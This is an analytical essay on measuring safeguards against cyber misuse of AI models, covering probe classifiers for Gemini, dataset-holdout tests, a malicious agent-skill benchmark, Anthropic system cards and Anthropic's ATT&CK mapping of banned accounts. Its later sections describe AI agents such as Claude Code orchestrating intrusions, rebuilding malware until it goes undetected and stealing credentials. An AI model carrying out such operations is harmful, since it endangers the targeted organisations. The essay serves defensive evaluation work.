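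The classifiers are probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. If the probe's score for a request is above a threshold, the company can step in before the model answers. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe costs very little to run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read every request.

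### Test data that differ from the training data

The paper uses nine test sets, four of harmless requests and five of attacks. Security experts selected and labelled the short attack requests and the short hard negatives. The hard negatives include questions about famous breaches, requests to check code for vulnerabilities and questions from people taking security courses. The ordinary requests come mostly from real users, with personal details removed.

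The team generated the multi-turn conversations. The harmful ones begin innocently and become malicious, while the harmless ones look as if they might turn malicious but never do. The team made the long inputs by attaching whole code repositories to a short request. The harmless long inputs average over 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the attack request can come at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

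No request appears in more than one of the training set, the validation set (used to choose the threshold) and the test set. The ordinary training requests come from one Google product, and those for validation and testing come from another. None of the validation requests involve coding, but all of the test requests do. A probe that had only learned how one product's users write would therefore do badly on the test.

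The table compares the team's chosen probe against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a fixed prompt asking it to classify each request. The second column applies only to the probe, since Flash had no special training for this task.

| Test set | Similar items used to build the probe | Flash's errors | Selected probe's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Training, validation | 0.3% flagged | 0.7% flagged |
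| Short hard negatives | Training | 14.09% flagged | 6.71% flagged |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Training | 19.67% flagged | 11.48% flagged |
| Long harmless requests | None | 0.7% flagged | 1.23% flagged |
| Short attacks | Training, validation | 8.58% missed | 8.58% missed |
| Multi-turn attacks | Training | 13.51% missed | 26.25% missed |
| Long attacks | None | 6.06% missed | 3.03% missed |

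Testing only on short inputs would have hidden a fault in the simplest probe, which averages its score over the whole text. It missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones, because a harmful sentence hardly changes an average over a million tokens. The selected probe uses the score of the highest-scoring short stretch of text, so the surrounding code affects the result much less.

Most of the classifiers missed a larger share of attacks after a language model had rewritten the requests to disguise their purpose.

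Flash flagged hard negatives about 50 times as often as ordinary requests, so people doing legitimate security work would face far more false alarms than the average user. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model given the same prompt, flagged only 6.71% of the short hard negatives but missed 16.01% of the short attacks. The team also tried eight other prompts, and none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks.

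The paper doesn't state how many hard negatives it used, but nearly all the rates for the short ones are multiples of 1/149, and those for the multi-turn ones are multiples of 1/61, so the sets probably contain 149 and 61 items. With 149 items, the 95% confidence interval for Flash's 14.09% runs from about 9% to 21%. The rates for short attacks likewise fit a set of 431 items, although the paper lists 918. There are 33,132 ordinary requests, so the test measures the false-alarm rate much more precisely on these than on the security questions where false alarms are most common.

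### What a catalogue could add to expert labels

The experts judged the text of a request and couldn't know who would send it. The paper's example of a short attack is a one-line question about how to carry out SQL injection, which is a standard topic in security courses. The hard negatives include students' questions, so some requests could probably have gone into either set, like the neutral prompts that Lukošiūtė and Swanda used to test refusals.

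The paper doesn't report how often two experts agreed, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of the errors on disguised attacks. Some of the short "attacks" may be mislabelled too, in which case part of Flash's 8.58% is correct behaviour.

A catalogue such as ATT&CK could help the test set cover a wider range of attacks. The paper's descriptions of its data don't break the attacks down by technique, so a low overall miss rate could hide a tactic that the classifier misses almost completely. A builder could assign each attack to a tactic, write more items to fill the gaps and report a miss rate for each tactic. This would take a larger test set. If 431 attacks were spread evenly over ATT&CK's 15 tactics, each would have about 29, and the margin of error on a miss rate near 9% would be about 10 percentage points.

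ATT&CK records what intruders have done, so it can't supply the harmless half of the test. The builder still has to find out what administrators, students and professional testers ask about the same techniques. A technique label also doesn't show whether the person asking has permission. Some warning signs, such as how an attacker orchestrates AI agents, appear only across a whole operation, not in a single request.

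### One score from nine error rates

A classifier with a lower threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. To choose a threshold, and later to rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into a weighted average:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on set $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The team chose these weights because attacks are rare in real traffic (the paper says "true negatives" are rare, evidently by mistake). It wanted the classifier to almost never flag an ordinary request but could accept occasional false alarms on hard negatives.

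The weights imply a judgement about harm. Suppose that a share $p$ of requests are attacks, that missing one costs $M$ and that a false alarm costs $A$. The expected cost per request is

$$p \times M \times \text{FNR} + (1-p) \times A \times \text{FPR}$$

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Giving false alarms ten times the weight of missed attacks means that $(1-p)A = 10pM$. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then $M$ is about 1,000 times $A$. In other words, the weights treat one missed attack as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. A company that thought an attack was much worse than that would need different weights.

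The choice of weights also affects which classifier comes first. The team originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. With the final weights, Flash has the lowest error of the 16 classifiers. With the original weights, it came eighth of 15, and a probe that missed 92% of the long attacks came third. Changing a metric after seeing the results can favour a preferred answer, but the paper discloses the change and publishes both sets of results.

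The single score has two limitations. The validation data contain no hard negatives, so their weight of 2 did not affect the thresholds. Also, Flash's nine published error rates give a weighted error of about 3.1% under the formula, but the paper lists 2.04%. The paper may group or select the test sets in a way that the formula doesn't show, so the separate error rates are a safer basis for comparison.

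### Why a good classifier can be wrong 97% of the time

Flash's error rates look low, but their practical meaning depends on how common attacks are. On a test set with equal numbers of short attacks and ordinary requests, the share of Flash's flags that would be correct is

$$\frac{0.9142 \times 0.5}{0.9142 \times 0.5 + 0.003 \times 0.5} \approx 99.7\%$$

If only one request in 10,000 is an attack, the same error rates give

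$$\frac{0.9142 \times 0.0001}{0.9142 \times 0.0001 + 0.003 \times 0.9999} \approx 3\%$$

If we assume that one in 10,000 requests is an attack, a million requests would include 100 attacks. Flash would catch about 91 of them and would also flag about 3,000 harmless requests. The real share of attacks could be higher or lower.

This calculation also leaves out the hard negatives. If legitimate security questions made up 1% of requests and Flash flagged 14.09% of them, they would add about 1,400 false alarms per million requests. That would be nearly a third of all false alarms, and only 2% of flags would be correct.

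For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate on all harmless requests would have to fall to about 0.009%. The set of 33,132 ordinary requests is barely large enough to confirm such a rate, because even a result of no false alarms would establish only, with 95% confidence, that the classifier's true rate is below about 0.009%.

A company therefore has to decide what happens after a flag. If a flag automatically blocks the user, thousands of innocent people lose an answer for every hundred attacks. If it triggers a second check, a high false positive rate mainly costs money. Kramár and colleagues tested a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the wide error bars leave some doubt about the difference.

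### Holding out whole datasets

Changing the source of the test data, as Google DeepMind did with its ordinary requests, can reveal how much a classifier depends on irrelevant features. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied this systematically with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The results don't translate directly into error rates for cyberattack requests, because the malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads).

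The usual procedure is to mix all the datasets and set aside a random part for testing. Fomin compared this with training on every dataset except one and testing on the one left out. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A simple probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with the usual procedure and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, which means it ranked 0.4% of pairs wrongly in the first case and 8.8% in the second.

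The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four models and differed greatly between datasets. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe was trained without any of its data, but on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

One likely reason is that a classifier can infer a prompt's label from the style of its dataset. Of the 17 datasets in the main comparison (after Fomin merged one very small dataset into a related one), six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A classifier that recognises the style of a company's old emails can label them all as benign without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

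However, this doesn't prove that the shortcut causes the whole gap. Leaving out a dataset can also remove a type of attack from the training data, and a new type would be harder to classify even for a classifier that ignored style. When Fomin removed 14 features that appeared to depend on particular datasets, performance hardly changed, so the paper doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data also failed to close the gap. The best improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and one reduced it by 1.75 points, apparently because it removed some useful information along with the signs of the source.

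Even without a remedy, the method gives a more realistic estimate of how well a classifier will perform on unfamiliar material. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would perform against someone deliberately trying to evade it.

The practical lesson for test builders is to get attacks and harmless items from the same sources where possible. The Gemini data partly do this. Security experts selected both the short attacks and the short hard negatives, and the same experts helped create both kinds of multi-turn conversation. A probe that flagged everything that sounded like a security expert would wrongly flag the hard negatives.

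### Merging labels from 13 sources

Labels from different sources may also mean different things. Wang, Liu and colleagues faced this problem in *Malicious SkillBench* (August 2026), when they merged 13 public collections of agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to give an AI agent a new ability. A malicious skill can steal passwords or make the agent run harmful code. A classifier for skills inspects a package rather than a user's request, but the labelling problem is the same.

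The sources had labelled skills by different methods. Some had run the skills and watched what happened, some had inserted the malicious part themselves, and others had relied on an automatic scanner. Wang and colleagues recorded the evidence behind each label and did not treat a scanner's verdict as proof that a skill was malicious or harmless. Only 2,251 of the 48,217 supposedly benign candidates had strong enough evidence.

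Wang and colleagues then removed duplicates, which reduced the malicious records from 8,414 to 7,539. They excluded another 34 skills because one source labelled the text malicious and another labelled the same text benign. The final set has 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills.

To compare threats across the collections, they defined 11 categories of attack, such as credential access, persistence and data exfiltration. Several of these resemble ATT&CK tactics. They could assign 4,983 of the 7,505 malicious skills (66.4%) to these categories using only the original labels and fixed rules for translating them. They left the rest uncategorised rather than use a language model to guess.

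Leaving some skills uncategorised makes the coverage figures less complete but easier to trust. Code execution appears in 3,320 of the 4,983 categorised skills, or about 67%. The share among all 7,505 skills could be anywhere from 44%, if none of the uncategorised skills involve it, to 78%, if all of them do. Using a model's guesses would have produced a single figure and hidden the range. The 67% depends heavily on one collection, which supplied 2,755 of the 3,320 skills.

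The detection results support Fomin's warning. When Wang and colleagues split the data at random, a simple text classifier caught nearly all the malicious skills and flagged 9.4% of the benign ones. On three held-out collections, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. Keeping similarly structured skills from appearing in both the training and test sets made much less difference, so near-copies explain little of the drop in performance.

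The classifier had apparently learned to treat unfamiliar skills as malicious. Reporting only the share of attacks caught would have hidden this. Most of the false alarms, 293 of 340, came from a single collection, so the 62.4% rate is a poor prediction for any other source. It still shows that a classifier can raise many false alarms when its benign training examples come from too few sources. The three existing scanners that Wang and colleagues tested were no better. Two of them flagged about 1% of the benign skills or fewer, but one of these caught only 2.5% of the malicious skills and the other caught none.

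### What Anthropic discloses about its cyber classifiers

Developers also test the classifiers around their own models. Anthropic describes some of this work in its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 divides the tests of its cyber safeguards into coverage and robustness. The coverage tests deal with harmful requests, the search for vulnerabilities, and secure and defensive coding. In the robustness tests, Anthropic's staff and outsiders check whether people can get round the safeguards.

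Fable 5.1 is the version for general use. Because it is more capable at cyber tasks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepts that the classifiers will block some benign requests. Anthropic says these classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

Such comparisons depend on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic defines it as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". If Anthropic deliberately blocks a usually harmless type of request, blocking such a request isn't a false positive by this definition, but it would be in the Gemini test if experts had labelled the request benign. So the two companies' false positive rates would not be comparable even on identical requests.

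The labels can also change when the policy does. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, the safeguards now let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. If an earlier test set labelled a request to find flaws in source code as one to block, blocking it would now be a false positive. A builder should therefore store a description of the activity with each item, separately from the decision to allow or block it. A description that said only "finding vulnerabilities" would be too broad, because it covers both source code and compiled programs.

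Using more than two labels can make this easier. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's probes looked for three kinds of activity. Prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms, have almost no benign purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, have some benign purposes but could do serious damage. Ordinary dual uses, such as detecting vulnerabilities, are frequently benign. The probes didn't block anyone, because only vetted defenders had access to the model. Vetting gives some of the information about permission that a request's text lacks, so the same label can lead to different decisions for different users.

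The security company NeuralTrust describes the safeguards of Opus 5 as a two-stage system, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a language model trained as a classifier. In the earlier calculation, Flash produced 91 correct flags and 3,000 false alarms. If a second stage confirmed 90% of those attacks and dismissed 97% of the false alarms, 82 attacks and 90 false alarms would remain, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. That is probably optimistic, because the second classifier may well misclassify the same requests as the first. The test set for the second stage should therefore consist of conversations flagged by the first.

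System cards also report tests of the model's own refusals, which are separate from a classifier's blocks. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. A user gets no answer if the model refuses or a classifier blocks the request. If the model refuses 5% of legitimate security requests and the classifier blocks 10%, between 10% and 15% would go unanswered, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Measuring the actual figure would require testing the complete system on the same harmless requests.

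## Anthropic's record of real misuse, set against MITRE's list of techniques

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts whose malicious cyber activity it could describe in enough detail to match to ATT&CK. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) counted the techniques for which these accounts had used Claude. These counts give test builders evidence of what attackers ask a model to do, which ATT&CK does not record. The mix of requests was very different from the mix in CyberSecEval.

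### From banned accounts to technique counts

Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched the behaviour in each summary to techniques in version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, across all 14 tactics. If a summary mentioned a user asking Claude to list the administrators on a hacked server, for example, that would count as an observation of Account Discovery.

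An observation probably means that an account used a technique at least once, because the average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques. If repeated uses counted separately, the average would probably be much higher. An account that asked for one piece of malware therefore seems to count as much as one that asked for 500.

The study includes ATT&CK's techniques for mobile devices as well as its Enterprise techniques, so dividing the 482 by version 18's 691 Enterprise entries would not show that misusers had covered 70% of the catalogue. Seven of the 32 Defense Evasion techniques that Guru and colleagues observed are mobile techniques.

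### What the accounts used Claude for

| Technique or tactic | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (whole tactic) | 84.4% |
| Develop Capabilities | 69% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses | 54.9% |
| Process Injection | 30.3% |
| Lateral Movement (whole tactic) | 6.5% |

People used 560 of the 574 accounts in the second row to seek help with malware. Only 54 accounts were used for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all observations. Exfiltration and Impact each made up 2.8%, and Privilege Escalation made up 2.4%. Guru and colleagues also saw relatively little work on cloud infrastructure or on breaking out of containers, although both are common in real attacks.

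CyberSecEval divides its prompts equally among ten categories, so 30% of them cover Lateral Movement, Exfiltration and Privilege Escalation, which make up only 5.9% of Anthropic's observations. The test has no category for Resource Development, the tactic that contains Develop Capabilities. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's prompts are closer to the observed mix in that Defense Evasion is their largest category and none cover Lateral Movement, but they also lack Resource Development.

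The difference is smaller than the category names suggest, because prompts in other categories may still ask for malware. A CyberSecEval prompt filed under Persistence could ask for a program that secretly restarts with the computer. ATT&CK classifies writing that program under Resource Development and using it on a victim's machine under Persistence. Many of the prompts could reasonably have both labels. A fair comparison would require mapping the 1,000 prompts by the method Anthropic used for its accounts.

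The mix of observed techniques also changed slightly between the first and second halves of the year. Account Discovery rose by 8.9% and Automated Exfiltration by 6.2%, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and Phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a modest shift from preparing attacks towards working inside networks.

### Weighting a score by frequency

A test builder could use such counts to weight a model's compliance rate, as Google DeepMind weighted its classifiers' error rates.

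In a made-up example, two models take a test with only two categories, malware and lateral movement. The 560 accounts for malware and 54 for lateral movement are in a ratio of roughly 90 to 10, so the frequency weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Model | Helps with malware | Helps with lateral movement | Overall, equal weights | Overall, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 40% | 24% |
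| B | 50% | 20% | 35% | 47% |

Model A is slightly more compliant than model B with equal weights, but B is about twice as compliant as A with frequency weights.

The frequency-weighted rate estimates the share of misusers' requests that would get help. It is a poor measure of danger if rare requests do more harm than common ones. Someone who asks for help with lateral movement may already be inside a company's network, while a novice's malware may never run on anyone else's computer. To account for this, a builder could multiply each category's frequency by the average harm that the model's help adds per request.

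If helping with lateral movement does 20 times as much harm as helping with malware, the weights become 0.9 and 2. A then scores 48% and B 29%, so A is again the more worrying model.

Nobody has measured these harms, but a builder may not need an exact figure. In this example, A is worse than B if helping with lateral movement is more than 6.75 times as harmful as helping with malware. Equal weighting also relies on an assumption about harm. Given the observed frequencies, it assumes that helping with lateral movement is nine times as harmful.

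How often people ask for help with a technique also depends on what models can do. People have little reason to ask a model for help with something it does badly, so a rare request may become common once a better model appears. A test that dropped rare techniques would give no warning of this.

### How Anthropic scored each account's risk

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It has three parts:

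- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's malicious intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence reveals about them and how they try to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and tool use.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is. Programming interfaces and coding agents such as Claude Code get the most points because they can automate actions.
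- Impact, up to 30 points, combines the scores of Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' assessments of actual or possible consequences.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead because they want to notice someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. If that person got 30 points for Threat, 30 for Vulnerability and none for Impact, the sum would be 60 and the product zero. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

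Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports only weak correlations between technical skill and the rest of the score ($r = 0.28$) and between the number of techniques and the whole score ($r = 0.27$). Squared, these values mean that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score, and the number of techniques for about 7% of the variation in the whole score. Skill was also only loosely related to the number of techniques, with the least skilled users averaging about 16 and the most skilled about 20.

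Guru and colleagues conclude that skill and breadth are poor guides to how much an attacker gains from AI. That may be true, but imprecise measurements also weaken a correlation. The observed value is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a measure without random error. If Claude's skill grades and the rest of the score both had a reliability of 0.6, an observed 0.28 would mean a true correlation of about 0.47. Guru and colleagues give no reliability for either. Claude may also have graded skill partly by the quality of work that Claude itself had produced for the user.

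In another check, they removed skill from the score, and the ranking of the accounts hardly changed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. This shows that the skill grades have little effect on the ranking, but the ranking could still be wrong, because the two versions of the score share all their other components.

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But Guru and colleagues also say that lateral movement is among the activities they weight most heavily when scoring risk, so the weighting may explain some of this difference. An independent test would compare the scores with data that wasn't used to calculate them, such as breaches that victims later reported.

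### An extreme case with an ordinary list of techniques

One actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many techniques, and several low-risk actors used more than 30.

Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group connected the steps. The group gave Claude Code access to standard hacking tools, and the agent ran them, read the results and chose what to examine next. It exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected login credentials inside the network and used them to reach other systems. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final download of stolen data.

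A list of techniques doesn't show how much an intruder relied on a model. Two intruders might both list a company's accounts, steal an administrator's password and log in to another server. One might spend a week on it and ask a chatbot for an occasional script, while the other leaves an agent to do it overnight. Both intrusions would get the same three ATT&CK labels.

Guru and colleagues reported in June 2026 that ATT&CK had no identifier for this kind of orchestration, for an AI's decisions about what to do next, or for execution without human intervention. They also reported that all 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK. But they made those observations by matching the summaries to ATT&CK's entries, so behaviour without an entry could not be recorded, and the fit isn't evidence that the catalogue is complete.

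The score of 100 doesn't prove that orchestration made GTG-1002 dangerous, because the group was unusual in other ways too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group broke into government systems. Such a group would probably have scored highly for Threat and Impact even if people had chosen every step. Still, the case shows that a count of techniques can miss the most serious attacker in a dataset. This is another reason to include tasks that join several steps, as CyScenarioBench does.

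### MITRE's response

Guru and colleagues proposed new categories that would cut across ATT&CK's tactics and describe agentic and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE in June 2026.

By then, MITRE had added the attack to version 19 of ATT&CK as a campaign. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* assigns it ordinary techniques and mentions the AI in comments. For instance, MITRE labels the attackers' use of Claude Code to search internal databases for high-privilege user accounts as Account Discovery, as it would if a person had typed the queries.

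Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains this approach by saying that MITRE catalogues behaviour rather than tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. This suits someone who watches system logs, since a search for administrators leaves much the same traces whoever started it. It is less helpful to an AI evaluator, who wants to know whether the model or a person decided to search.

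In version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, MITRE added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a campaign about an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The release summary doesn't name the new techniques or mention orchestration, so the claim that ATT&CK has no identifier for orchestration needs to be checked against the current list before it is repeated.

Part of the gap may be easier to fill outside ATT&CK. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maintains Attack Flow, a method for turning incident evidence into a diagram of connected steps. The diagram can show, for example, that a password stolen in one step made the next possible. A test builder would still have to add who or what chose each step.

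### Attacks since the June study

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out attacks directly or orchestrated them. Anthropic says GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by publicly available software for running attack agents.

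One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modify and rebuild it until it went undetected. A Chinese-speaking group used a lead agent to divide work among many others, and saved target lists and stolen credentials so later sessions could continue the campaign. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

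Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable and new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". They can't show how common orchestration is, so they don't necessarily conflict with the June study, in which most accounts were used to seek help with malware and few to work inside networks. They do show that a test made of single requests leaves out real forms of misuse, such as a campaign that continues over many sessions.

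They also make orchestration a weaker sign of exceptional danger. Guru and colleagues expected orchestration to distinguish the most dangerous attackers as hands-on techniques became common. If lone criminals and state agencies now both use agents this way, an evaluator will need to look at how well the agents work and what they can reach.

In the September report, Anthropic also discusses uplift, which it judges by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Investigators estimate what the attackers would have managed without AI. Unlike the results of a laboratory trial, these estimates come from real attacks, but they have no comparison group.

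### Whose misuse the record contains

With 832 accounts, chance alone would move the 6.5% figure for lateral movement by only about 1.7 percentage points either way. How accounts entered the dataset is a much larger source of uncertainty. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The study omits misuse not found in these ways, and banned accounts whose activity was too unclear to map.

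This could easily distort the frequencies. Suppose Anthropic detects 60% of the accounts that ask for malware but only 20% of those that ask for help with lateral movement, because such requests resemble ordinary network administration. If detected accounts are split 90 to 10, the true split is

$$\frac{90}{0.6} : \frac{10}{0.2} = 150 : 50$$

or 75 to 25. Lateral movement would be two and a half times as common as it looked. The error could also go the other way, since investigators may spend more time on intrusions into networks and write fuller summaries of them.

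The same problem affects the study's most striking trend, a rise in the share of accounts with medium risk or higher from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which these percentages can't establish because they describe the make-up of a selected sample and not its size.

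The data also come from a single company. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder who used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's logs would contain only the Claude part of such an attack, and nothing from attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Those attackers may want different kinds of help.

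Even the number of attackers is uncertain. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but one person can open several accounts and several people can share one. The September report describes a hacktivist who used only stolen access keys for a month, so the accounts belonged to innocent customers.

### ATT&CK depends on what people publish

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", but analysts can only add the observations that reach them. Version 20 contains 61 campaigns. For GTG-1002, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists two references, both published by Anthropic. If Anthropic had not published them, the campaign might not be in ATT&CK. A company that publishes more about misuse of its models will therefore appear more often in ATT&CK, whether or not attackers prefer those models.

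MITRE's catalogue can also omit important details from the original reports. MITRE says Claude Code performed a series of operations, including exfiltration, "at approximately 30 entities". Anthropic originally reported that the group had targeted roughly 30 entities and that investigators had confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. A test builder who relied on MITRE's wording could greatly overestimate the agent's success.

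The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *more threat informed in more ways with more defenders* (2024) describes Sightings, a project that offers another way to estimate how common a technique is by collecting anonymous observations from organisations. Sightings could include attacks that never make the news, but contributions are voluntary, and organisations with good monitoring probably have more to report. Its figures also cover attacks in general, and a technique that is common in attacks can still be rare in conversations with a model, perhaps because attackers already have an ordinary tool for it.

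### How often two people would choose the same label

Guru and colleagues don't report how often two people, or two models, map the same summary to the same techniques. The differences could be large, since even GPT-5 missed the expected technique in about a quarter of AthenaBench's short scenarios. That figure measures a model against an answer key rather than agreement between analysts, and newer models may do better.

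Disagreement between analysts affects even a simple count of techniques. If two analysts each find 16 techniques in an account's summary and 12 of them match, the F1 between their lists is 0.75. The count is 12 if both analysts must identify a technique and 20 if one is enough. GTG-1002's total of 30 also depends on such choices.

Counts of rare techniques are especially sensitive to wrong labels. Lateral movement's 0.7% is about 97 observations. If Anthropic's procedure had wrongly given that label to just 0.5% of the roughly 13,800 observations that didn't involve lateral movement, about 69 of the 97 would be mistakes. The same number of errors would barely change the count for malware.

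To check this, two people could independently map a random sample of the summaries, as experts did with attack reports for CTI2TTP, and publish how often they agreed before settling their differences.

### Labels that change between versions

Anthropic's study used version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK, although version 19 had come out five weeks before the study was published. Version 19 split Defense Evasion, the most common tactic in the study, into two tactics. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that MITRE also merged Impair Defenses with two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools. Impair Defenses was the label for 54.9% of the accounts in the study.

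If a study next year finds the new technique in 45% of accounts, this wouldn't show that fewer attackers interfere with security software, because the old and new labels may not cover the same behaviour. The number of Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques has also grown, from 691 in version 18 to 706 in version 20, so the median account could include one more technique even if nobody behaved differently.

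When MITRE updates its list of techniques, Anthropic can map its summaries again to the new version. Outsiders have only the published totals, and they can't simply add these together when MITRE merges two techniques, because some accounts may have used both. If 55% of accounts used one technique and 30% used the other, anywhere from 55% to 85% used at least one.
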